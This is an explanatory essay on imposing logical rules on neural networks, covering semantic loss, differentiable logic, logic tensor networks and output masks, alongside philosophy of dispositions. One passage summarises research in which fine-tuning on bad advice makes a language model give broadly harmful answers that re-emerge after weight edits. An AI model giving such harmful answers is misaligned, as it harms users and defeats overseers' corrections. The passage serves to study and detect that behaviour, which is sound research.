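# Logical constraints in neural network training compared with symbolic filters at inference

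## Where a rule can act on a neural network, and what it means to change a disposition

Engineers can impose a logical rule on a neural network in two ways. They can train the network with a penalty for breaking the rule, which changes the network itself. Or they can leave the network unchanged and put program code between it and its users to block or correct any output that breaks the rule. Training penalties come mostly from neurosymbolic AI, the field that combines neural networks with symbolic logic. Blocking code is used where a program has to read a language model's output, and also in robotics. The output may follow the rule with either approach. But if somebody removes the code, or copies the network without it, the output depends only on what the network tends to do by itself.

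### Networks, training and inference

A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons, each of which holds a number. The connections between neurons carry weights, which set how strongly one neuron influences another. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) describe how a neuron gets a new value. It multiplies its neighbours' values by the weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. To classify a photograph, the network takes the pixels as input and repeats this operation layer by layer. The values in the last layer are the output, for example one number each for "cat", "dog" and "horse". One such pass through the network is an inference step. A language model performs one for every token (a word or fragment of a word) it writes.

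Training sets a network's weights by reducing a loss, a single number that measures how bad an output is. For a picture of a dog, the loss might measure how little probability the network gave to "dog". The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Training software nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this over many examples. Developers usually freeze the weights afterwards. Code that acts only at inference can change a system's output but not the weights inside it.

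### Writing the rule down

Take the rule "exactly one of these three outputs may be on". Call the outputs A, B and C, each of them either on (true) or off (false). Propositional logic joins true-or-false statements with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and in that notation the rule reads:

(A ∨ B ∨ C) ∧ ¬(A ∧ B) ∧ ¬(A ∧ C) ∧ ¬(B ∧ C)

The formula is true when exactly one of the three outputs is on. Three of the eight possible combinations satisfy it.

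First-order logic adds objects and phrases like "for every", so one formula can cover every picture a network receives. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) uses a burglar alarm as an example: for every video and every seismic reading, the alarm should be on if and only if the video shows a burglary or the reading shows an earthquake. Most systems cannot work with such a formula directly, so they ground it, which means substituting every possible object for every variable until only propositional formulas remain. A rule about adding two handwritten digits becomes 1,900 propositional formulas, because each digit has ten possible values and there are nineteen possible sums.

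For text, the natural format is a grammar, a set of instructions for building permitted strings piece by piece. If a language model must report the three outputs as a string of ones and zeros, the grammar permits only 100, 010 and 001. The grammar of a programming language permits infinitely many strings, which no finite propositional formula can do.

### The same rule in four places

Start with the loss. Suppose a network gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, independently of one another. The chance that exactly one of them is on is

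0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.404.

Training can use a penalty that grows as the probability of satisfying the formula falls. Semantic loss is the best-known example. Such a penalty has a gradient, so training can adjust the weights to put less probability on the forbidden combinations. The system does not use the formula after training.

A penalty for breaking a rule is a soft constraint, because it discourages violations during training but leaves them possible afterwards. The training loss adds this penalty to the ordinary error on the data, with a multiplier that sets how much the rule counts. Belle, Benedikt and colleagues (2025), in *Logic and Neural Networks*, the report of a research seminar, consider a robot arm that must not exceed a certain speed and a self-driving car that must always stop for a person. Training finds weights that make the combined loss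 small, but those weights may still allow violations, which is why Belle and colleagues call enforcement an important open problem. *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (2026) attributes the difficulty to soft satisfaction itself, whichever penalty a developer picks.

Data can also teach a network a rule without any penalty. If the rule is that no two labels can be on at once, correctly labelled examples already follow it. In one group of tests, *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) found that semantic loss changed the average F1 score (a measure of predictive accuracy from 0 to 1) by at most 0.02, although on sudoku, one of the most tightly constrained tasks, the gain was 0.11 to 0.15. The paper's tentative explanation for the small change is that the plain classification loss was already lowering the probability of invalid combinations. So a network that follows a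 rule after penalty training may have learned it mostly from the data.

The rule can instead go into the last layer. Most classifiers end in a softmax, which exponentiates each raw score and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one; the system then picks the largest. d'Avila Garcez and Odense point out that this layer already encodes some logic. For three outputs, it amounts to A ↔ ¬B ∧ ¬C, with matching formulas for B and C, which is the exactly-one rule again. Applying a softmax to the raw scores behind 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 gives roughly 0.71, 0.27 and 0.02. Discarding the five forbidden combinations and rescaling the three permitted ones gives exactly the same figures (0.288 divided by 0.404 is 0.71, and so on), so the layer computes directly what the penalty can only approach through training.

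A constraint of this sort is hard because the output cannot violate it, whatever the weights are. In the soft version of the burglar alarm example described by Derkinderen and colleagues, three networks predict burglary, earthquake and alarm, and a penalty discourages inconsistent predictions. The hard version has only two networks, and a logical layer computes the alarm from their outputs, so the predictions cannot be inconsistent. However, this guarantee comes from the layer. Gradients pass through the layer during training, and the weights behind it adapt to it, but training does not require those weights to produce consistent outputs without it.

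Some hard steps do not let gradients through. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) describes a simple workaround that enforces the rule only at inference, so the rule does not affect the weights. The workaround solves an optimisation problem to find the best permitted combination given the network's scores.

The remaining two places are also outside the network. A language model generates its string one character at a time, so after a first 1, a mask can set the probability of another 1 to zero. An output filter checks the complete string against the formula. If the string is 110, the filter rejects it and either triggers another attempt or substitutes a default.

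### Masking a disposition and removing it

In philosophy, a disposition concerns what a thing would do in certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. A glass is fragile even while it sits in a cupboard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the simplest analysis, on which a thing is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if it were struck.

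Packed glasses are a problem for that analysis. Johnston (1992), in *How To Speak of the Colors*, imagines a glass cup that shatters in stages: a few bonds break, the cup deforms, and then many bonds break. A packing company fits a support inside the cup to prevent the deformation. The cup would now survive a blow, but Johnston holds that it is still fragile and that the packing, which is outside the glass, masks the fragility. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, makes the same point about poison, since an antidote can work by changing the body of the person who takes it while leaving the poison unchanged. Cooking contaminated food does change the disposition, because the food stops being poisonous. So does annealing a new glass joint to make it less fragile, a glassblower's practice that Lewis (1997) uses as an example in *Finkish Dispositions*.

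A token mask or an output filter is packing in this sense, while training, when it works, is closer to annealing. *On Dispositional Masks* observes that a glass in bubble wrap has a masked disposition even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, a filter that has rejected nothing may not yet have been tested on the inputs that would provoke a violation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to the verdict on the glass from the philosophers Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen, who say that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. By the same reasoning, a network together with its mask is disposed to follow the rule, and someone buying the whole system could sensibly describe it that way. Lewis answers with the example of a sorcerer who guards one glass from a production line, ready to cast a protective spell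 the instant anything hits it. The other glasses from the line are fragile, and this one is their exact duplicate, so it must be fragile too. That argument needs the premise that exact duplicates have the same dispositions, which the encyclopedia rejects. One of its counterexamples is a key that loses its disposition to open a particular front door when the owner changes the lock.

For neural networks, I think, the duplicate is more than a thought experiment.

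People copy, leak and redeploy files of network weights, and these copies do not include the filter. This is a practical reason to treat a disposition as a property of the weights, defined as what the trained weights tend to produce across situations when no outside code restricts the output.

"Tend" allows for degrees. The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that a thing is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which it is struck, so one glass can be more fragile than another. This suits networks, whose outputs are probabilities. One objection in the encyclopedia is that nobody has a good way to measure proportions across an endless variety of cases, and the same problem applies to the possible prompts for a network.

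### Three ways to tell them apart

The most direct check is the removal test, which involves removing the mask, filter or shield and observing what the network does. For a language model with a mask on its output, this can be done without generating any text, by reading off the allowed mass, the total probability the model gave to all permitted options before the mask was applied. The three-output network above had an allowed mass of only 0.404, even though its masked output looked flawless.

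Removing the external filter tests a network's disposition only on the inputs somebody tries. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which applies Aristotle's account of character to language models, argues that outputs under sampled conditions do not single out the disposition behind them. A network might also contain something that masks its own disposition. Bird describes an irascible man who thinks anger a sin. If he takes a drug that makes him placid, he loses his irascibility, but if he bites his tongue, he is irascible throughout. Philosophers dispute whether something internal to an object can mask its disposition, but training might leave an old tendency in place and add a second one that suppresses it, in which case removing the external filter would reveal nothing. The test also doesn't suit every design. A classifier without its softmax produces raw scores that nobody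 trained to work as on-off switches.

A network that learned the rule only as a pattern in its training examples may break it on inputs unlike them, such as darker photographs or an unusual prompt. *EigenBench* (2025) gives some idea of how much context can matter. It combined five language models with five persona prompts and computed a trust score, a measure of value alignment, for each of the 25 pairs. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the model for 21%. The paper takes the 21% as evidence of dispositions that persist across prompts, which seems fair, but the 79% is a good reason to distrust any test that uses a single prompt.

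However, results on unusual inputs are hard to interpret. A network may have learned the rule but fail because it misidentified what was in the picture. Passing can also be meaningless, because a network that outputs only A for every input always satisfies the exactly-one rule.

Researchers can inspect a network's internal representations to find what carries a behaviour, then intervene on it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, did this for a tendency unrelated to logical rules. Further training on bad advice about a narrow subject can make a language model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nadaf compared the model's internal activity on identical text when the prompt framed the speaker as reckless and when it framed the speaker as cautious, and extracted a small set of directions that captured the difference. Blocking those directions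 throughout the further training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking an equal number of random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 45.4%. Together, the blocking and adding experiments are much stronger evidence that these directions carry the behaviour than a correlation would be.

The same study also found that three edits to the weights after training left the disposition in place. In the clearest case, the misalignment came back at the same dose as in an unedited model, and about 97% of the structure carrying it had re-formed inside the region the edit had cleared. These results come from one 14-billion-parameter model, and the blocking that prevented misalignment also abolished the narrow behaviour that the training had instilled. *Functional Emotion Without Character* cautions that a disposition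 spread over many internal features may not show up when any single one is inspected. It suggests disturbing the network's internal state, then stopping and checking whether it returns to where it was, which would distinguish a stable disposition from a response that somebody is steering at that moment.

### What is open and what is settled by definition

If we define a disposition as a property of the network's weights, it follows that a filter acting only at inference cannot change one. This is hardly a criticism of filters, since a guaranteed speed limit on the robot arm may matter far more than what the controller would do without the limit.

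Whether training produces the disposition its designers intended is an empirical question, because changing the weights is necessary but far from sufficient. d'Avila Garcez and Odense note that networks trained with logic in the loss often fail to encode the knowledge exactly, especially where the rule and the data conflict. Older methods set the weights by hand, with a proof that the network implemented the rule, but further training on data could erase the rule. A network can also satisfy a formula under an unintended interpretation of its terms. Outside code sometimes affects the weights indirectly, when developers train a network with the mask already in place or use a filter's verdicts to retrain it.

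## Semantic loss: training on the probability that a rule is satisfied

Semantic loss turns a logical rule into a training penalty by asking how probable it is that the network's outputs obey the rule. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, introduced it for networks whose outputs are yes-or-no statements, each with a probability. Imagine tossing a biased coin for every output, so that an output with probability 0.6 comes up "on" six times in ten. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that the resulting combination satisfies the rule. For a formula α and output probabilities p₁ to pₙ, that is

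L(α, p) = −log Σ [ Π pᵢ (for outputs on in x) × Π (1 − pᵢ) (for outputs off in x) ],

where the sum Σ runs over every combination x that satisfies α. The expression in square brackets is the probability of one combination. If the outputs are certain to satisfy the rule, the sum is 1 and the loss is 0. As the sum approaches zero, the loss grows without limit.

### A worked example

Take the exactly-one rule again, with probabilities of 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. Three combinations satisfy it:

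- only A on: 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336
- only B on: 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096
- only C on: 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.056

The total is 0.488, and its negative natural logarithm is 0.717.

The effect of turning A on depends on the other two outputs. It satisfies the rule if B and C are both off (probability 0.56), breaks it if exactly one of them is on (0.38), and makes no difference if both are on. The probability of satisfying the rule therefore rises by 0.56 − 0.38 = 0.18 per unit increase in A. The same subtraction gives −0.24 for B and −0.26 for C. Dividing by the current probability of satisfying the rule, 0.488, and reversing the sign gives the gradient of the loss, which is about −0.37 for A, +0.49 for B and +0.53 for C. Training therefore pushes A up and the other two down. A step of a tenth of the gradient would take the outputs to roughly 0.64, 0.25 and 0.15, and the probability of satisfying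 the rule to 0.52.

This calculation doesn't use the correct label. If the picture shows B, the semantic loss still pushes towards A, and only the ordinary loss on labelled data pushes the other way. The semantic loss can also lower the highest output. With the earlier outputs of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, all three fall at first, because B is so likely to be on that raising A would break the rule more often than satisfy it.

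### Why this formula

Many other penalties would also shrink as a network came closer to obeying a rule. Xu and colleagues therefore listed the properties such a loss should have and proved that semantic loss is the only function with all of them, up to a constant multiplier.

The most important property of semantic loss is monotonicity. If everything that satisfies one rule also satisfies another, the first rule's loss must be at least as large as the second's. Two formulas with the same meaning must therefore have equal losses, because each is at least as strict as the other. A programmer can write the exactly-one rule as a list of prohibitions or as a list of permitted combinations without affecting training.

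Some other ways of turning logic into a loss lack this property. Probabilistic soft logic, an older system that gives statements degrees of truth, computes "X and Y" by adding the two values and subtracting one, with a floor of zero. Joining a statement of value 0.6 to a copy of itself with "and" therefore lowers the value to 0.2. Xu and colleagues tried two encodings of the exactly-one rule in this system. One gave a constant value and the other varied by less than 0.01, so neither was useful for training.

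Most of the remaining axioms are less surprising. The loss is zero when the formula is always true or when the network gives a definite answer that satisfies it. A formula with a single variable gives the same loss as an ordinary training label. Swapping the names of the variables doesn't change the loss, and if two rules apply to separate sets of outputs, their losses add.

The last axiom requires the exponential of the negative loss, with a suitable base, to add across formulas that cannot both be true, such as "only A is on" and "only B is on". This already assumes most of the conclusion, because adding across exclusive events is part of the definition of a probability. The uniqueness theorem also assumes that the outputs are independent, since adding losses corresponds to multiplying probabilities. Critics later focused mainly on this independence assumption.

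### Counting combinations with a circuit

Logicians call a combination that satisfies a formula a model of that formula. The sum in the definition adds up the probabilities of the models, so it is a weighted model count. Listing all the combinations works for three outputs, but each further output doubles the list. A grid with 24 possible edges has about 16.8 million combinations, and training has to repeat the sum for every example.

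Xu and colleagues avoid the list by compiling the formula into a circuit of AND and OR gates, once, before training starts. For the exactly-one rule the circuit amounts to

(A ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬C) ∨ (¬A ∧ B ∧ ¬C) ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬B ∧ C).

Software then replaces every AND in the circuit with multiplication and every OR with addition. For input probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the circuit computes a probability of 0.488 that the rule is satisfied. A second pass, from top to bottom, computes the derivative of this probability with respect to each network output. Both passes take time proportional to the size of the circuit.

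The same calculation gives the wrong answer when applied to the rule as people normally write it, "at least one is on, and no two are on together". Its four clauses have probabilities of 0.776, 0.82, 0.88 and 0.94, which multiply to 0.526. Multiplying them is invalid because the clauses share variables and so are not independent. The arithmetic is exact in a compiled circuit because the inputs to an AND gate never share a variable and at most one input to an OR gate can be true at a time.

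However, the circuit may be enormous. Weighted model counting is #P-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to problems where finding even one may take exponential time. The rules of 9-by-9 Sudoku amount to 810 statements that two cells differ, and about 6.67 × 10²¹ of the 9⁸¹ possible grids satisfy them all, according to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026). No existing exact compiler can turn those rules, for example, into a circuit of manageable size, and the type that Xu and colleagues used fails even on the 6-by-6 version.

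One response is to stop the compiler early. The partial circuit then covers only some of the permitted combinations, so it gives a lower bound on the true probability. Lucile Dierckx, Alexandre Dubray and Siegfried Nijssen warn in AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026) that a partial circuit's gradient may point the wrong way even if its probability is nearly right. In the worked example, a circuit containing only the combination "B alone" would push B up and A down, the reverse of what the full circuit does.

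Their solution is to build a second circuit from the forbidden combinations the compiler has found so far. If it has found only that A and B cannot be on together, and that event has probability 0.18, then the probability of satisfying the rule is at most 0.82. Using both circuits limits the error in the gradient with almost no extra computation. However, the limit can be loose, and the researchers tested the method on Bayesian networks (probabilistic models with no neural component) and had not yet tried it in a full neurosymbolic system.

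*Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* approximates the table that records which combinations a rule permits. It stores the table as a chain of small matrices, called a tensor train, and compresses the chain when combining several rules makes it too long. If the table's overall error is at most ε, so is the error in the probability. On arithmetic and scene-understanding tasks, this method handled problems too large for the exact compiler. Its estimates were orders of magnitude more accurate than those from multiplying the clauses' probabilities as if the clauses were independent.

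However, better estimates did not always produce better networks. The crude multiplication still led to nearly 99% accuracy on individual digits when the task was to read a Sudoku grid from images. It did much worse on arithmetic with long numbers, where nearly half of its training runs failed. The rules for neighbouring columns of a sum share a carried digit, and treating the rules as independent allows one column to carry a 1 that the next column never receives.

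### What the 2018 experiments found

Xu and colleagues tuned the multiplier on the semantic loss separately for each task. They chose simple networks for their hardest rules because they wanted to make the effect of the loss visible rather than achieve record results.

One task was to find the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with a third of its edges missing. The network received the two endpoints and the missing edges, and had to mark each edge as on or off the path. There were 1,600 examples, a fifth of them reserved for testing. The other task used rankings of ten kinds of sushi from 5,000 people. Given a person's order for six kinds, the network had to predict the order of the other four. It had sixteen yes-or-no outputs, one for each pairing of item and place, and only 24 of the 65,536 possible output combinations are valid orders.

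| Test result | Grid, ordinary loss | Grid, with semantic loss | Sushi, ordinary loss | Sushi, with semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output obeys the rule | 6.99% | 69.89% | 2.72% | 55.28% |
| Whole answer correct | 5.62% | 28.51% | 1.01% | 13.59% |
| Individual labels correct | 85.91% | 83.14% | 75.78% | 72.43% |

The ordinary loss scores each label separately, so when two routes are plausible, a network can score well by giving intermediate probabilities to the edges where they differ. To produce a valid path, it has to choose one route, and a wrong choice makes several edges wrong at once. This probably explains why accuracy on individual labels fell slightly while the other two measures rose.

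No code corrected the predictions during testing, so these figures already amount to a removal test. The penalty greatly changed the network's own outputs, but about 30% of the paths and 45% of the sushi rankings still broke the rule, on test examples from the same source as the training data.

Xu and colleagues also used the exactly-one rule to train image classifiers with few labels. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they kept only 100 labels. An ordinary loss cannot use the unlabelled images, but a semantic loss can, because exactly one digit is correct for each image even if nobody knows which. Average accuracy over ten runs rose from 78.46% to 98.38%. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing pictures, it rose from 69.45% to 86.74% with 100 labels.

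These gains are in recognising images, since a classifier that reports its highest-scoring class always names exactly one and so already obeys the rule. The semantic loss pushes the network to choose confidently on unlabelled images, which helps it find a better boundary between the classes. Xu and colleagues also tried a standard uncertainty penalty that uses no logic and reached 96.27% on MNIST, so roughly nine-tenths of the improvement was available without the rule. The advantage of semantic loss is that it extends to paths and rankings, where they knew of no straightforward way to apply the uncertainty penalty.

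With all the MNIST labels, adding the semantic loss barely changed accuracy, from 99.34% to 99.36%. A network that fits its labelled examples already satisfies the rule on them. The semantic loss is then almost zero, its minimum, so its gradient is too small to change the weights much. The small average gains in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* fit this pattern. A semantic loss can only correct violations that occur during training, and once those are gone it does nothing to prevent violations on inputs the network has never seen.

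### Semantic loss for language models

The networks in these experiments produce all their outputs at once, whereas in a language model the probability of each token depends on everything before it.

This causes no trouble if the rule concerns only the next token. The probability of satisfying the rule is then the allowed mass, and the semantic loss is its negative logarithm. *Constraint-Aware Training* (2026) shows that if the training text obeys the rule, the ordinary loss for each token already includes this semantic loss, plus a term that concerns the choice among permitted tokens.

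The probability that a rule is satisfied is much harder to compute when the rule is about a whole text. A circuit is efficient because it can reuse intermediate results, such as the chance that B is off, which is 0.7 whether A is on or off. In a language model, the chance that the tenth token is a particular word depends on the previous nine, so computing it exactly requires summing over every possible nine-token opening. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, point out that computing the probability of even one such token is #P-hard in general. The computation is hard even for a simple rule, because the difficulty comes from the model's distribution.

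Their pseudo-semantic loss approximates that distribution around a single sample. The model generates a text, then scores every version of it with one token replaced. Rescaling the scores at each position gives the probability of every token there, given the rest of the sample. The method treats these probabilities as independent, so they can be fed into a compiled circuit as a classifier's outputs would be. The circuit computes the probability that a text near the sample satisfies the rule, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

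The approximation covers a fairly narrow neighbourhood around the sample. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, its entropy (a measure of how widely a distribution spreads) was about 35 bits, against 81 for the model itself. The approximation was close to the model's own probabilities near the sample, but Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge they do not know what guarantees it can offer in general.

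Ahmed and colleagues used the pseudo-semantic loss to make GPT-2 less toxic, with a rule that forbade a list of swear words and slurs. GPT-2 generated 100,000 texts without prompts, and an automated toxicity scorer divided them into a cleaner half and a more toxic half. They fine-tuned the model on the cleaner half with the ordinary loss and applied the pseudo-semantic loss around texts in the more toxic half. They compared this with SGEAT, an existing method that also fine-tunes GPT-2 on its own non-toxic text but has no logical penalty. They also tested every model with a word ban, which masks the listed words.

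For the test, each model generated 25 continuations of each prompt from a large public collection. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 was toxic.

| Model | Without the word ban | With the word ban |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.11% | 27.92% |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic text (SGEAT) | 14.05% | 10.73% |
| Fine-tuned, with pseudo-semantic loss | 9.80% | 9.20% |

Masking the listed words in the original GPT-2 helped only a little, presumably because a text can be toxic without containing any of them. The model trained with the penalty did far better even without a mask, and removing the mask worsened its result by only 0.6 percentage points. The penalty also did not noticeably damage the model's general ability. The model predicted ordinary web text slightly better than the SGEAT model did, though slightly worse than the original GPT-2.

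Most of the improvement, however, came from fine-tuning without any logical constraint, which lowered the rate from 34.11% to 14.05%. Some of the further drop to 9.80% may be due to the toxic texts, which the SGEAT model never trained on. Ahmed and colleagues measured toxicity, not how often the forbidden words still appeared, so the table is only indirect evidence that the model learned the rule. The version of GPT-2 they used, with 124 million parameters, is also very small by current standards.

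### The assumption that outputs are independent

The imaginary coins in the definition are tossed independently, so the result for A does not affect the result for B. Most systems that use semantic loss make this assumption, so a network with n outputs needs only n probabilities instead of one for each of the 2ⁿ combinations.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, argue that the assumption distorts what a network learns. In their main example, a network looks at a traffic light, and the rule is that red and green cannot both be on. If the network gives red the probability r and green the probability g, the probability of satisfying the rule is 1 − r × g. This reaches 1 only if r or g is exactly zero.

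Suppose glare makes it impossible to tell which lamp is lit. The network should then assign probability 0.5 to "only red" and 0.5 to "only green". Two independent outputs of 0.5 cannot express this, because they also give a probability of 0.25 to both lamps being on. Training on the rule therefore drives one lamp's output towards 0, even though there is no evidence about which lamp is off.

van Krieken and colleagues proved that the same bias arises for other rules. Independent outputs reach zero loss only when enough of them are fixed at 0 or 1 to guarantee the rule, whatever the remaining outputs do. For the exactly-one rule with three outputs, all three have to be fixed, so the only points with zero loss are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each of these points is isolated from the others. A network that has settled on A can reach B only by passing through outputs with a higher loss,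 so the rule itself makes an early mistake harder to correct.

*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (Faronius and Dos Martires, 2025) attributes the problem to an incomplete loss. The 2024 analysis used only examples that satisfy the rule. The complete loss also uses examples labelled as violations, and penalises the network for giving those a high probability of satisfying the rule.

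To test this, Faronius and Dos Martires represented each lamp by a picture of a handwritten digit, 1 for on and 0 for off. They trained two independent networks on 3,200 pairs of pictures labelled only as permitted or forbidden. The networks learned to recognise each lamp's state correctly. When the researchers left out the forbidden pairs, the networks classified both lamps as off for every pair, even when both were on. They also trained a single network with a separate probability for each of the four combinations. Although this network was more flexible, it performed badly because it assigned most of the probability to the same permitted combination for every permitted pair.

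This remedy isn't available when a rule holds for every real input, because there are no genuine violations to train on. Faronius and Dos Martires note, though, that semantic loss often supplements an ordinary loss on labelled data, a case the 2024 analysis does not cover.

In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) replied that the traffic-light test was too easy. The forbidden pairs always show two 1s, so they reveal which picture is a 1. The researchers instead used pairs of digits labelled only by whether the two differ. In all 20 runs the network learned to predict the label, but in 11 it swapped 0 and 1, an example of a reasoning shortcut.

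A network with independent outputs cannot split its probability evenly between just the two readings. Giving every digit a probability of 0.5 would put 0.25 on each of the four pairs, so the network would give a perfectly predictable label a probability of only 0.5. A network with joint probabilities for the pairs, trained with a different loss that rewards an even spread, learned to put 0.5 on each possible reading. But on the traffic-light task, the same design identified only 75.73% of the digits, compared with 99.87% for independent outputs trained with semantic loss.

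I think the two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Treating outputs as independent works well if the examples determine the correct outputs, but otherwise leads to unjustified certainty. A network trained with semantic loss may therefore satisfy a rule partly because it has become overconfident.

Allowing outputs to depend on one another can also help a network follow the rule. Ahmed and colleagues trained networks to draw the minimum-weight path across maps from the computer game *Warcraft II*. With independent outputs, 56.9% of the paths were valid, and semantic loss raised this to 61.2%. A network that chose each step based on the previous ones reached 76.6% with no penalty and 79.0% with the pseudo-semantic loss. The change of design raised the share of valid paths much more than either penalty did, though the networks also differed in other ways.

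*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that avoids some of the limits of assuming independence. It starts with every symbol hidden and reveals the symbols gradually. The outputs are independent within each step, so the usual circuits still work, but each step depends on the symbols already revealed. On tests that included finding paths in images and driving by rules, the system was more accurate than earlier neurosymbolic predictors, and its confidence was a good guide to how often it was right.

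## Differentiable logic and logic tensor networks: training on degrees of truth

Computing a semantic loss exactly can be impossible for rules as large as Sudoku's. Differentiable logic avoids this computation by assigning a number to each of the smallest statements in a formula, then combining the numbers with simple arithmetic until the whole rule has one. For a rule without "for all", the amount of computation grows only with the length of the formula. However, the final number is generally not the probability that the outputs satisfy the rule, and it depends on the arithmetic a developer picks for "and", "or" and "implies".

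### Turning connectives into arithmetic

DL2, short for "Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics", is a system that Fischer and colleagues published in 2019. It measures how badly a formula fails, so zero means that the formula is true. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, set out its main rules:

- x ≤ y becomes max(x − y, 0)
- "X and Y" becomes the sum of the two losses
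- "X or Y" becomes their product

Suppose a robot arm must keep its speed at or below 2 metres per second and its grip at or below 10 newtons, and a network outputs 2.5 and 10.3. The two losses are 0.5 and 0.3. If the arm must meet both limits, the losses are added to give 0.8, and reducing either violation lowers the total by the same amount. If meeting one limit is enough, the losses are multiplied to give 0.15. Training then pushes harder on the grip, which is closer to its limit, and once the arm meets one limit, the total is zero and training no longer reduces the other violation.

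DL2 has no operation for "not". It replaces a negated comparison with the opposite one, so "not x ≤ y" becomes "y < x", and it rewrites "X implies Y" as "not X, or Y". The penalty for a violation depends on the units. As Flinkow and colleagues point out, the penalty is 1 for 21 ≤ 20 and 1,000 for 21,000 ≤ 20,000, though both values exceed their limits by 5%.

The other common choice is fuzzy logic, which is much older than deep learning. Logicians developed it for vague statements such as "this person is tall", which can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. A value of 0.7 means that the person is fairly tall, which is different from a 70% chance of being tall. Many neural networks already produce outputs between 0 and 1, so developers can use them directly as truth values. The version called product logic uses these operations:

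- "not a" is 1 − a
- "a and b" is ab
- "a or b" is a + b − ab
- "a implies b" is 1 − a + ab, known as the Reichenbach implication

With only zeros and ones, these formulas give the same answers as ordinary logic. The last one is "not a, or b" multiplied out.

### How a logic tensor network learns

A logic tensor network (LTN) applies this arithmetic to first-order logic. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) describes Real Logic, the language of LTNs, and illustrates it with 14 imaginary people, some of whom smoke, have cancer or are friends.

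The first step is to connect the symbols to numbers. Each person becomes a vector of five initially random numbers. Each predicate ("smokes", "has cancer", "is a friend of") becomes a small neural network that takes one or two of these vectors and returns a truth value. LTN researchers call this step grounding, which here does not mean substituting objects for variables.

The developer then expresses the available knowledge as formulas. Some are facts about individuals, for example that person *a* smokes. Others are general rules, such as "smoking causes cancer", "friendship is mutual" and "everyone has a friend". Labelled data are also written as formulas, so the system needs no separate loss for them.

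To evaluate "everyone who smokes has cancer", the software runs the two networks on all 14 vectors and applies 1 − a + ab to each person. This gives 14 truth values, which "for all" has to combine into one. LTNs use

1 − [mean of (1 − aᵢ)^p]^(1/p),

where the exponent p sets how much the worst cases count. For truth values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the result is 0.70 with p = 1 (the plain average), 0.59 with p = 2 and 0.42 with p = 6. As p grows, the result approaches the lowest value, 0.3. "There exists" uses a similar mean that approaches the highest value instead.

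A final mean of this kind combines the scores of all the formulas into one satisfaction level. The loss is 1 minus that level, and gradient descent adjusts both the networks and the vectors that represent people to reduce it. After training, a user can run the "has cancer" network without the formulas.

The example deliberately includes two people, *f* and *g*, who smoke but do not have cancer, which contradicts the rule that smokers have cancer. The trained system slightly altered the given facts about these two people. It also partly ignored a rule that the friends of smokers smoke, because obeying it more closely would have lowered the overall satisfaction. The system had no cancer data for the second group of people, and it predicted cancer in the smokers among them. LTN training can therefore apply a rule to people without labels, but it trades each rule off against everything else in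 the list.

Badreddine and colleagues also tested LTNs on adding handwritten digits. The training examples were pairs of images labelled only with their sum. The rule was that the two images show some pair of digits with that sum. If the sum is 3, the possible pairs are (0, 3), (3, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the gradient reaches only those. A comparison network without the rule classified each pair of images directly by its sum. The table also includes DeepProbLog, an earlier system that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic programs.

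| Correct sums on test images | Comparison network | LTN | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit numbers, 30,000 examples | 95.95% | 98.04% | 97.20% |
| One-digit numbers, 3,000 examples | 70.59% | 93.49% | 92.18% |
| Two-digit numbers, 15,000 examples | 47.19% | 95.37% | 95.16% |
| Two-digit numbers, 1,500 examples | 2.07% | 88.21% | 87.21% |

The rule helped most when examples were scarce. However, about one LTN run in five got stuck near its starting point, so the LTN and comparison figures are averages over the best 10 of 15 runs. Setting the exponent for "there exists" to 2 from the start gave poor results on two-digit numbers, because a higher exponent gives more weight to whichever digits happen to score highest in an untrained network. Raising it gradually from 1 to 6 worked best.

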